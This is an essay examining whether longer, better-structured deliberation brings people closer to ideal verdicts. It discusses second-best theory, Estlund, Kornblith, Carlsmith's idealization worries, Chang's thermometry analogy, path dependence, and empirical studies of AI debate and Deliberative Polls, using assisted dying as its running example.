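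Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods that consumers value equally. One good carries a 10% tax that the government can't change. If a second good carries a tax of up to 9.6%, abolishing that tax makes people worse off. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing any tax of up to 61% on the second good makes people worse off, and the best rate is about 26%. The fixed tax drives buyers away from the first good, and a tax on the second reduces excessive switching to that good.

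Like the tax on the second good, the mistake about consent is a defect, and correcting it would be a clear improvement if it were the only one. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and argues that the theorem applies in many other fields, including the choice of moral and political principles. Whether a particular improvement helps depends on what else is wrong, though the theorem doesn't imply that partial improvements usually do harm. A policy maker therefore needs specific knowledge of the market in question, as Lipsey insists. The organisers of a jury would similarly need to know which mistakes their programme leaves in place.

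### Estlund on copying the ideal

The philosopher David Estlund applied the theory to political discussion in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006). He starts from an ideal deliberation in which everyone affected has an equal say and the result isn't influenced by wealth, power, prejudice or dishonesty. Some theorists want real institutions to mirror this ideal as far as possible. Estlund thinks that would be a mistake for political life in general, because when some people break the rules of good discussion, those who keep politely offering reasons may let the rule-breakers win.

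Suppose a rich farm lobby has won over legislators with campaign money. Estlund would let opponents of farm subsidies respond outside the assembly with loudspeakers and other tactics that have no place in a calm exchange of reasons. Their noise takes the discussion further from the ideal, but it may bring the decision closer to the one an ideal discussion would have produced. He compares this to answering a gun at your head by pointing one back. The resulting conversation isn't free, but the first gunman has less power to dictate its outcome. Estlund uses the ideal mainly as a template for finding where real discussion has gone wrong. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) again recommends starting from the ideal and looking for ways to offset the damage where real discussion departs from it.

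The organisers of the weekend could try this with the mistake about hospices. If no statistic can undo the effect of the films, they could show another film, about a woman who asked to die because her family made her feel like a burden. An ideally reflective person would need neither. But to choose a film of the right strength, the organisers would need to know how far the earlier films had moved people. A film that was too powerful would push support below 50%.

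Estlund makes an exception for formal settings such as legislatures and town meetings, where he thinks people should behave as they would in the ideal deliberation, at least when things haven't gone too badly wrong. His reasons are that a meeting has clear boundaries, its participants are few and visible, and anyone the rules restrain can be as loud as she likes elsewhere. A citizens' jury seems to fit this description, so he would presumably approve of its moderators and turn-taking rules. But the last reason is weaker when the jury's verdict serves as a benchmark, because researchers would use the verdict unchanged, whereas protesters can still influence a legislature after a bad debate.

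### Arguments that reverse one another

More deliberation can take people further from the ideal verdict even if they are unbiased and hear only sound arguments. In the holiday debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, for example, the objection about the passport moves the judge from Bali to Alaska, and the reply about the expedited service moves her back. Irving and Askell also sketch a longer version, in which the next objection is that the service costs too much and the reply is that the flight will cost far more anyway.

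Suppose that these four arguments are the only ones and that each reverses her verdict. Bali is then the ideal verdict. A judge who stops after three arguments chooses Alaska. She is wrong despite having considered three quarters of everything relevant, while a judge who chose Bali on a whim is right. If nobody knows whether the number of arguments in such a chain is odd or even, a judge who has heard 99 of them is no more likely to be right than one who has heard none.

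Someone who finds each argument decisive when she hears it will vote according to which one she heard last before the ballot. A debate about assisted dying, for example, can go back and forth several times. A supporter argues that competent adults should be free to decide when to die, so the law should let them. An opponent replies that some would ask to die only because their relatives wanted them to. The supporter suggests that two doctors could interview each patient in private to find out. The opponent answers that a patient under pressure may hide it from the doctors, and then the interviews would give a false sense of safety. The supporter responds that patients under the same pressure can already refuse a ventilator, and few people want to forbid that.

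Irving and Askell partly answer this by arguing that when a skilled debater loses on its strongest argument, the loss is evidence against the arguments it left out. This holds only if debaters can predict which arguments will win and the debate ends because someone ran out of replies. One of Irving and Askell's trial debates, about quantum computers, ended because the debaters reached the limit on words and time, though the judges still identified the truthful debater. A jury also stops when its time is up, even if someone could still answer the last point.

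### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith gives a different argument against the missing premise. In 2012, he used findings from psychology to argue that reflection isn't a reliable way to reach the truth. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) separates Kornblith's case into two arguments.

One reason to doubt that better conditions bring a better verdict is that people don't know why they believe what they believe. In a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people choosing between stockings in a row picked those at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left. Asked why, the participants mentioned the knit or the workmanship. If reflecting means examining our reasons, we may often be examining reasons we have just made up.

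Kornblith also argues that reflection seldom changes a belief, and that when it does, the change is often no improvement. People search in ways that favor evidence for their beliefs, and they accept and remember that evidence more readily than evidence against them. He concludes that reflection is mostly an exercise in self-congratulation. On this view, Ruth could think alone about assisted dying for a year and end up more confident in the answer she started with.

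Ambardekar grants the psychological findings for the sake of argument. He answers the first argument with the example of a detective who suspects a butler but doesn't know what first raised the suspicion. The detective can still go back over the evidence and find that it points to the butler's employer. Similarly, Ruth can look again at how hospices work without knowing why she opposes legalisation.

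Ambardekar answers the second argument by saying that the evidence concerns people reflecting alone, and that people are much better at finding fault with other people's arguments than with their own. In one experiment, researchers presented participants' own arguments to them as someone else's, and more than half of those who were fooled rejected the arguments. Groups also do well on puzzles such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. (The answer is five minutes.) Ambardekar cites a report that 83% of people working alone get at least one of three such puzzles wrong, but that nobody does in groups of three or more.

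That is a very clean result, but puzzles are a favourable case. Once one member of a group sees the answer, she can prove it to the others, whereas nobody can prove to a jury how much weight a dying patient's wishes deserve. One of Ambardekar's political examples is a New Haven neighbourhood with a mugging problem. Residents, police, engineers and accountants began with the idea of a police car on the corner and ended with solar lamps on a bridge, which worked. But they all wanted fewer muggings and only had to work out how to achieve that. On questions of value, he points to the British debates that helped end slavery in the colonies, but admits that debates in the United States produced no such agreement and that the dispute ended in civil war.

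He also accepts that like-minded groups can become more extreme and that very deep disagreements can harden people's views. He claims only that Kornblith hasn't shown social reflection to be unreliable. That seems right, but it is far from showing that a weekend of discussion brings people closer to their ideal verdicts.

If Ambardekar is right, real people need opponents to point out their mistakes, which the ideal leaves out because an ideal reasoner makes none. People judge their own arguments more leniently than everyone else's, so in a discussion one person's bias can check another's, much as Estlund's theory would lead us to expect. A day of reading alone would be a cheaper benchmark and closer to the solitary ideal, but more exposed to Kornblith's criticism.

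### When more deliberation helps on average

A defender of deliberation could accept that it sometimes makes things worse and still think it the best option, arguing that if we don't know which way people's remaining mistakes skew their judgment, we should correct the ones we can. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made a similar argument in 1977. He held that policy makers who know very little should meet whichever ideal conditions they can, because a departure from them is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way, and the losses would outweigh the gains.

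Lipsey replies that Ng began with an economy that had only one distortion. Real policy makers face many, and Ng's own assumptions then favour leaving everything as it is. Lipsey also rejects Ng's assumption that the damage always grows faster the further a policy departs from its best setting, and without it he finds no general presumption in favour of any policy. Similarly, the claim that better conditions for deliberation bring better verdicts on average has to rest on some assumption about how people's mistakes are distributed.

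One sufficient assumption is that the mistakes are numerous and independent. Suppose there are 16, each equally likely to add or subtract three points of support. Correcting just one is as likely to move support three points further from the ideal as three points closer. Correcting 12 brings support closer to the ideal in 57% of cases, leaves it equally far away in 29%, and moves it further away in only 14%. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 12 points to six.

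This is a good argument for deliberation if a weekend corrects a large and fairly random share of people's mistakes. But the share may not be random. Briefings and expert witnesses are best at correcting mistakes about matters of record, such as what a law says. If those mistakes mostly make the law look dangerous, and the mistakes that remain mostly make it look necessary, support will end up too high even if the weekend corrects many mistakes.

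Adding people also helps only under certain conditions. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If 11 people vote independently on a yes/no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, so the group does worse than a single member would.

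Arguments that reverse one another's effects are less of a problem if each is weaker than the last. Suppose support for a law starts at 50%, the first argument raises it by 24 points, and later arguments alternately lower and raise it.

| Arguments heard | Support if all are equally strong | Support if each is half as strong as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 50% | 62% |
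| 3 | 74% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% |
| Eventually | Never settles | 66% |

When the arguments weaken, support still changes direction every time, but its distance from the final figure falls from 16 points to eight, four, two and one. People who stop early are then only slightly wrong. Arguments might well weaken like this in practice, because competent advocates tend to begin with their best points. But the most important consideration could be one that takes months to understand or that nobody in the room has thought of.

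### What a settled verdict shows

Repeated surveys of the kind O'Flynn and Sood propose could show whether arguments are losing force, as long as researchers introduced new evidence and arguments between surveys. If fewer people changed their minds each time, and those who did moved less, that would support the defence. The researchers would need to follow individuals, not just the group's average. They could also hold back one strong argument for each side until opinion seemed to have settled. If those arguments changed very few minds, it would be more reasonable to think that other arguments wouldn't change many either.

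A stable verdict is weak evidence without such a test. Once the group whose support rose to 65% has understood the clause on consent, nothing else in its programme corrects the mistake about hospices. Its support could stay at 65% for three months and be 15 points too high the whole time. Opinion can also settle because people are tired, have grown attached to what they said in front of the others, or have run out of things to say. Another group might settle just as firmly on a different answer.

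Researchers know they have stopped too early if opinion is still changing, but if it is stable, they have to find out what the participants never heard, and the programme's designers may not know that either.

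## The circularity in choosing and checking a deliberative process

The designers of a jury on assisted dying decide what its members hear, from whom and for how long. If they knew the right verdict, they could try several programmes and keep the one that led most people to it. But they convene the jury because they don't know the right verdict, so they can't use it to choose the programme. Checking the result is circular in the same way. People trust the jury's verdict because the process was good, but the most direct evidence that the process was good would be a record of right verdicts.

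Some choices avoid this circularity. Organisers can check that a briefing quotes the bill correctly, or that a doctor's figures match her source, without any view on whether the bill should pass. But many of the choices people argue about can't be checked without such a view.

### Balance, expertise and bias

Almost everyone agrees that a briefing should be balanced. Suppose the organisers give every position the same number of pages. If they count two positions, for and against changing the law, opponents of any change get half the briefing. If they split support for change into a law limited to the last six months of life and a law with no time limit, opponents get a third, though both briefings treat all positions equally. The organisers could instead divide the pages according to how many people hold each view, but that favours the existing opinions that deliberation was supposed to improve.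 If they gave more space to better arguments, they would be judging the arguments before the jury did.

Choosing experts is no easier, because an expert is relevant if she knows about something that matters to the decision, and the organisers have to decide what matters. If the decision depends on how much pain hospices can relieve, a palliative care doctor is the obvious witness, but if it depends on whether someone who relies on her relatives can choose freely, a psychiatrist or a disability campaigner may know more. Whether a priest is an expert on the subject depends a good deal on whether his religion is true.

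Bias is the hardest thing to identify without knowing the right answer. Suppose a man says he would rather die than have a stranger wash him, but patients who need such care usually mind it much less than they expected. The organisers could correct his forecast by letting him meet some of those patients. He would then know how he would probably feel, but he would still have to decide whether his future contentment matters more than his present pride. An organiser who calls his pride a bias has made that decision for him. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias about value if there is no independent truth about it. A moral realist has an answer, but she can't look up the truth either, so in practice she is no better at telling whether the man's pride is a mistake.

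### Carlsmith's three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to identify the right procedure for idealizing a person: by criteria independent of her attitudes, by her current attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have if she were idealized. Nobody could carry out the procedures he discusses, but the organisers of a real deliberation have much the same options.

Full information is Carlsmith's best candidate for a criterion that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are no facts about value, someone who knows everything else has nothing left to learn, so she has no reason to put off her decision. This is a good argument, but Carlsmith has doubts about it. Some people care little about the truth and would keep their comfortable illusions forever if they could, and it isn't obvious why their ideal selves should have to know everything. And, as Ruth's three convictions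 showed, conflicts between a person's values can survive full information, so someone still has to make a value judgment about how to resolve them. The organisers of a jury have to make value judgments earlier, because they can't give people full information and must decide which facts are worth including in the 24 hours available.

Perhaps, then, organisers should use whatever procedure people already accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes roughly this approach to chatbots. It uses Deliberative Polls as a standard for whether a chatbot's influence on political opinions is healthy, on the grounds that people only have to agree that the process is legitimate, even if they disagree about which way opinions should move.

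People may disagree even about which procedure to use. As Carlsmith points out, one person can be torn between procedures as well as between values, and telling her to use the best procedure doesn't help. A group that can't agree on a voting rule has the same problem if someone suggests voting on it. He also asks why attitudes about procedures should outrank all the others. One of his characters, Harriet, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people hope the wish prevails, but both are desires, and we need an argument to show that the desire about a desire has more authority. Similarly, Ruth might approve of citizens' juries and also be certain that doctors must never kill. If a jury votes for legalisation, she has to give up one of these attitudes, and her approval of juries doesn't settle which.

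Carlsmith's other objection is that this approach makes people infallible about procedures, when someone might sincerely endorse a way of thinking that would keep him ignorant for life. People also criticise procedures for the conclusions they produce. A woman who learns that her favourite method of reflection would make her abandon something she cherishes may reasonably hold that against the method. But once she judges the method by its conclusions, it can't also be an independent check on them.

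If a person's present attitudes can be wrong, we could appeal instead to the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, but Carlsmith asks how she is supposed to be idealized before she makes that choice. Far too many procedures would qualify if the test were whether people would choose a procedure after going through it.

Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. Today the altruist might call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say that it had opened his eyes. Anyone able to brainwash a person into living for paperclips could probably make him grateful for it too. Carlsmith concludes, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Self-ratification is people's approval of a process that has changed them, and the more thoroughly the process changes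 them, the easier their approval may be to get.

Adding more checks doesn't help either. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies approving every step. He then asks why he shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. He says this is a problem for defining value, but it needn't trouble someone who just wants a process she trusts more than her own present judgment. A benchmark only has to be such a process, so researchers can stop adding checks at some point. They still need a reason to think that the weekend improves on the quick verdict, and the participants' approval is a poor reason.

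### What satisfied participants can tell the organisers

Organisers can ask participants on the last day whether the event was fair and whether they learned anything. Suppose 95% of the weekend group say yes to both. We would expect this result if the weekend had brought them closer to their ideal verdicts, but also if a misleading film had won them over, since they would think the film had shown them the truth.

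Suppose a good weekend would satisfy 90% of participants and a subtly misleading one 85%. A researcher who thinks the two equally likely talks to one participant chosen at random. If he is satisfied, she should raise her confidence that the weekend was good from 50% to 51%. If he is dissatisfied, she should lower it to 40%. A complaint is therefore stronger evidence than a compliment. With enough participants she could tell 90% from 85%, but only if she knew what satisfaction rate to expect from a good weekend, and she would have to learn that from weekends she already knew were good.

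Evidence on confidence supports the same conclusion. Carro and colleagues had people question a single AI adviser that argued for one of two statements. Participants' average confidence in their answers rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they became slightly less accurate. In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their confidence rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence differs from satisfaction, but both are assessments of a process by people who have just been through it.

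In these experiments, confident people were more likely to be right than unconfident people who had been through the same kind of process. Among people who had read a debate, 61% chose the right statement, rising to 74% among those whose confidence was at least 75. But confidence was misleading as a way to compare processes, because the single adviser raised it more than a debate did and left people no more accurate. Unfortunately, organisers make this kind of comparison when they use satisfaction surveys to choose between formats.

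Organisers of a deliberative weekend could improve their surveys by asking participants on Friday what would make them distrust the process, and checking on Sunday whether any of it had happened. If a man says on Friday that he would distrust a programme with more films than statistics, the weekend hasn't shaped that standard, because he hasn't seen the films yet. The standard may still be a poor one, which was Carlsmith's complaint about relying on present attitudes. Complaints of unfairness from participants who got the result they wanted would also be worth hearing.

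### How scientists made thermometers without a standard

Scientists who wanted to measure temperature faced a similar circle. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that every workman marked his thermometers by a private standard. The remedy was to find fixed points, events such as the boiling of water that always happen at the same temperature. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature is hard without a thermometer.

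Fixed points didn't determine the readings between them. The NYU notes compare mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all read 0 and 100 at the same two points. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, a scientist would have to plot each liquid's expansion against the true temperature, which she can measure only with a thermometer.

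In the 19th century, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made a less ambitious check, testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this kind of agreement as a minimum requirement, since one situation can't have several temperatures just because the instruments differ. Agreement wasn't a final proof, because someone could always think of another feature to vary, so scientists had to judge when it was good enough to carry on.

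Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains it, inquirers start from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct it. People first trusted thermometers partly because the readings matched their own sense of hot and cold. Later they used thermometers to correct that sense. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but nobody now thinks the water has two temperatures. Cupples, in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds the same circular structure in measures of patients' quality of life, which is closer to a question of value than temperature is.

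Researchers could test deliberation similarly by convening six juries on assisted dying and varying the moderators, the venues and the people who write the briefing. If three juries voted for legalisation and three against it, all by equally large majorities, the format would fail Regnault's test, and the researchers could tell this without knowing the right verdict. They could also use debates and juries to correct each other. If an AI debater found a mistake in the jury's briefing, the organisers could fix it and use later juries to judge later debates.

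This is probably the best reply to the circularity argument. It shows that people can improve a measure without a secure starting point, and it gives researchers a practical way to reject bad formats. It is less good at confirming that a format works, because formats can agree and all be wrong, as six thermometers stuck at 20 degrees would be. Physicists could find such faults in other ways, because temperature is connected to melting, pressure, the working of engines and much else, and a bad scale would lead to errors in many of these areas. An ideal verdict on assisted dying has very few observable consequences. Repeated deliberation may also change what the participants value, and perhaps their ideal verdicts too, whereas water stays the same while scientists improve their thermometers.

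A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggests idealizing people iteratively, by "baby steps each of which ratifies the next". People would approve each change before it happened, as when a jury votes to hear another witness or to go on for an extra day. Such approval is much harder to get than gratitude afterwards, and Carlsmith thinks this kind of process is reasonable to defer to. The commenter expects it to stop helping quite soon, though, because once people have fixed the most obvious problems, they again have to ask which kind of idealization is best. Small mistakes can also add up. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving what a person cares about, and the risks are independent, the chance that it survives 100 steps is about 37%.

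### Three measures and no answer key

One statistical reply seems at first to avoid the circularity completely. Suppose researchers put a large set of yes/no questions to judges of AI debates, to weekend juries, and to people who spend a month reading and thinking alone. The researchers have no answer key, but they can count how often each pair of groups agrees. Suppose the debate judges agree with the juries on 62% of questions and with the solitary readers on 60%, while the juries agree with the solitary readers on 65%.

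If the three measures' errors are unrelated, these figures are enough to work out how accurate each measure is. Let a measure's margin be twice its accuracy minus one, so that a measure that is right 70% of the time has a margin of 0.4 and a coin toss has a margin of zero. It follows from the agreement formula given earlier that doubling an agreement rate and subtracting one gives the product of the two margins:

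- debate × jury = 0.24
- debate × private reading = 0.20
- jury × private reading = 0.30

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.16, the square of the debate judges' margin. Their margin is therefore 0.4 and their accuracy is 70%. The same steps give accuracies of 80% for the juries and 75% for the private readers.

But 0.16 is also the square of −0.4. If all three margins are negative, their products are the same, and the measures are right only 30%, 20% and 25% of the time. Three measures that are usually wrong can therefore agree with one another as often as three that are usually right. To rule this out, the researchers have to assume that at least one measure is right more than half the time. That is a modest assumption about most subjects, and it may well be true of assisted dying. It is less safe where a whole society could be mistaken. In a slave-owning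 country, a quick debate, a jury of citizens and a month of private reading might all have given the wrong answer to most questions about slavery.

The measures could also be accurate about something other than the ideal verdict. Suppose all three are noisy measures of what educated people in the country consider respectable opinion, which matches the ideal verdict on 70% of questions. If their errors about respectable opinion are unrelated to whether that opinion is mistaken, they are much less accurate about the ideal verdict than the calculation suggests.

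| Measure | If usually right | If usually wrong | If aimed at respectable opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of AI debates | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Weekend juries | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Private readers | 75% | 25% | 60% |

Every column has the same three agreement rates. If respectable opinion matched the ideal verdict on only half the questions, all three measures would predict the ideal verdict no better than a coin toss, but the agreement rates would stay the same.

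The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are unrelated. Suppose the true accuracies are 70% for the debate judges, 80% for the juries and 75% for the private readers, but the debate judges and juries share some mistakes, with a covariance of 0.03. These two groups then agree on 68% of questions instead of 62%. The calculation gives accuracies of 74%, 87% and 70% respectively, so the debate judges wrongly appear more accurate than the private readers. The researchers would see nothing wrong, because three accuracies can be chosen to fit three agreement rates exactly. A fourth measure would give six agreement rates for four accuracies, so a poor fit could reveal that some pairs shared errors, but it would not reveal a mistaken target common to all four.

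### Testing debate and deliberation where the answers are known

A researcher can avoid these assumptions by testing a process on questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues analysed decisions by 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics chosen to be unfamiliar to most of them, such as supersonic aircraft and black holes. Each participant first said which of two opposing general claims about the topic was true, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with the false one. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read an AI-written exchange, and in most of the experiments chose between the same statements again. For example, someone who thought that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft might readily believe that the United States studied supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up, when in fact it banned such flights.

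In the main debate experiment, 92 people read two copies of the same AI system argue for opposing statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% overall, from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who had started with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the others. Debate seems to have helped the misinformed most, although they were still wrong more often than right, and neither group's change was statistically significant by itself.

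The best result came from voting. The researchers took people from three experiments and sorted those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, on paper, so the members never met. When the votes of more confident members counted for more, the groups chose the right statement 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. With equal votes, they went from 43.1% to 62.5%, a difference of two groups out of 72. Most of the improvement presumably came from reading the debate rather than from voting, because the same groups did badly before it.

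Other participants discussed the question for three to ten minutes in online rooms with two to four people and a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate had already raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion added nothing further, because about as many people switched away from the right answer as switched to it. When people discussed the question with two AI systems instead, their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. These results are a reason not to assume that more deliberation always helps, but an online chat of at most ten minutes is a poor test of a weekend of deliberation with briefings and experts.

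The researchers also set up panels of AI judges, instructing each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels made up of copies of one system. The members mostly adopted the majority's answer. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. When agreement wasn't required, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels that mixed different AI systems and assigned backgrounds, but it didn't help panels of seven copies. These results fit the practice of Deliberative Polls, whose organisers recruit varied groups and don't ask them for a joint decision, though people may respond to majority pressure differently from AI systems.

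People know much more about COVID-19 than about supersonic airliners, and many have strong opinions about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 after questioning either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly assigned position. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with the single adviser.

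Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both camps. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after a debate than after a session with the single adviser, but about half of that gap arose because the adviser lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The corresponding gap for sceptics was 4.7 points and wasn't statistically significant. So debate can help people whose prior beliefs differ sharply, at least when they disagree about facts that scientists have checked.

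### Whether success on facts carries over to values

Carlsmith asks why people should reflect about values in whatever way works on questions with right answers, such as those in physics or statistics. If there is no independent truth about value, a method's success at finding truths elsewhere is no reason to use it here, and someone might reason carefully about physics and quite differently about what to care about. A moral realist has more reason to use the method, because she thinks there are truths about value to find, but she would still need to explain why a method that works in science should also work in ethics.

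Part of the success on factual questions should carry over to questions of value, because people's answers to those depend partly on facts. If an AI debater invents a figure for how many patients die in pain, an opponent can expose it, and a judge who can see through a false claim about masks can probably see through that one too. The verdict still may not improve, because correcting one mistake can leave another that it had been offsetting.

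These studies hardly test how people weigh values. Rahman and colleagues found that the debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence and very rarely on stories or appeals to empathy. On assisted dying, a debater who wanted to win would surely tell stories, and a judge's skill with conflicting studies of face masks doesn't show how she would handle those stories. Conviction may matter as well, since many people are very confident in their views on assisted dying. When judges started with the wrong answer, debate corrected them 62% of the time if they had little confidence in it, but only 33% of the time if they were very confident.

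Researchers can't just choose better test questions. Carro and colleagues explain that the subjects on which people have strong beliefs, such as divisive political issues, often have no agreed answer. They left such questions out because a change of opinion on them would not necessarily mean better judgment. Questions with an answer key therefore tend to differ from questions of value in ways that might affect the result.

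A partial test may be possible. Before a debate, Ruth could say that she would support a law only if two doctors had to see the patient separately. Researchers could then have two AI systems argue about whether she should support a long, complicated bill, and check her verdict against her condition and the bill's text. This would test whether the process helps people apply the values they start with or leads them not to. It wouldn't test whether her condition was a good one, and if she dropped it after hearing a good argument, the researchers couldn't tell whether she had made a mistake.

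No published study seems to compare quick verdicts from AI debates on questions of value with the results of longer deliberation. The nearest is *DeliberationBench*, in which Hewitt and colleagues used conversations with a single chatbot instead of debates. They took 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, climate policy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 people online and assigned three quarters to discuss one group of proposals with one of six AI systems, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel.

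People who discussed the proposals tended to move in the same direction as the participants in the Deliberative Polls. The relationship was statistically significant for the proposals on both American politics and chatbots, and there was no sign of it among people who talked about travel instead. But the polls brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the conversations did not. So quick and slow processes can push average opinion the same way but have different effects on who agrees with whom.

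Hewitt and colleagues present the match as initial evidence that the chatbots' influence is healthy, and they warn against training AI systems to maximise it. Whether the match is evidence about ideal verdicts depends on why it occurred. The chatbots and the polls may both have given people good reasons. But reports on some of these polls were public before the companies released the chatbots, and the companies may have trained the chatbots on those reports, along with the experts' arguments and the briefing materials. If so, the chatbots might match the polls partly because they learned from them.

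## How the order of reflection affects where it ends

Two juries on assisted dying could hear the same 20 presentations in different orders and reach opposite verdicts. One possible reason is that jurors have ordinary human limits, such as forgetting on Thursday what a doctor told them on Tuesday. In that case, people who forgot nothing and weighed everything properly would reach the same verdict in either order. But the order might matter even in ideal reflection. A person would then have several ideal verdicts, and the order in which she reflected would determine which one she reached.

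Ruth's three incompatible convictions, about ventilators, lethal drugs and the lack of any moral difference between them, show how order could matter even for someone who has no limits and makes no mistake of fact or logic. If she starts with a patient on a ventilator, she may become certain that the patient is entitled to have it switched off and, since she sees no moral difference, accept the lethal drug too. If she starts with a doctor holding a syringe, she may become certain that he must not use it and conclude that there was a moral difference after all.

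Organisers can find out whether real deliberation is path dependent by repeating it. The results wouldn't tell them how many ideal verdicts there are.

| | If there is one ideal verdict | If there are several |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated juries disagree | Order or chance led some of them away from it | They may have reached different ideal verdicts, or some may have gone wrong |
| Repeated juries agree | They may have found it, or made the same mistake | They may have followed similar paths to one of several |

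### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose Ruth is undecided and hears only two arguments. The argument that competent adults should be free to decide when to die is worth +4 to her, and the argument that relatives might pressure patients is worth −3. She supports the law if the total is positive. Each argument loses half its force if she hears it second, perhaps because she has already started to make up her mind.

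- If she hears the argument for the law first, the total is 4 − 1.5 = +2.5, and she supports it.
- If she hears the argument against the law first, the total is −3 + 2 = −1, and she opposes it.

If the second argument loses force only because Ruth has stopped paying attention, ideal reflection would restore it. Both arguments would then count in full, the total would be +1, and she would support the law. But perhaps hearing about frightened patients first changed what she cares about, and individual freedom now matters less to her. Ideal reflection would then have no lost force to restore, because the argument was worth +4 only to someone who hadn't yet thought about those patients. A researcher who saw only her votes couldn't tell these two explanations apart.

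### How opinions can settle in different places

People who start from the same place can settle on very different opinions, as a simple mathematical model called a Pólya urn shows.

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, two of the three balls in the urn are then red, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, after any number of draws, every possible number of reds drawn is equally likely.

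The share of red balls also settles down in every run. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Across many runs, the shares at which the urns settle are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so an urn is as likely to settle between 0% and 10% red as between 45% and 55%.

Reflection might work like this if each reason a person thinks of makes her more likely to think of another on the same side. Researchers who surveyed her repeatedly would see her opinion stop moving. If they then tested her with a strong argument they had held back, her opinion would barely change, just as one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds 1,000. Someone else who began with exactly the same thoughts could pass the same test with the opposite opinion.

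Order matters less when the urn starts with more balls. With one ball of each colour, the colour drawn first has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. With 50 of each, about 95% of runs settle between 40% and 60% red. If opinions behave like this, the order of a programme should matter less on assisted dying, which many people have thought about for years, than on a question they have never considered, such as how a chatbot should answer requests for political advice.

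The model doesn't show whether ideal reflection has one endpoint. If Ruth thinks of more reasons for the law only because they come to mind more easily, full information would correct the imbalance. But if each conclusion properly changes what she values next, an ideal version of her could follow the same process, and her endpoint could still depend on the order in which she reflects.

### An advisor who lives one life after another

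In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel gave a reason to think that an ideal advisor's perfect memory could cause order effects, even though it would seem to protect her from them. As crazy88 and the co-author explain, his argument relies on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

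An advisor might live first as a nurse on a cancer ward and then as a monk. In the monastery she remembers the ward, and may find the silence a relief, or a waste of time when people are dying. Another lives as the monk first and meets his first dying patient after 40 years of prayer. Both have lived the same two lives, but they may give Ruth different advice. Sobel's forgetful advisor would avoid this effect of order but would still face the problems that come with recovering the memories.

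In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) thinks that this objection and Rosati's similar one succeed against the usual statement of the theory, although one version of Railton's account might escape them.

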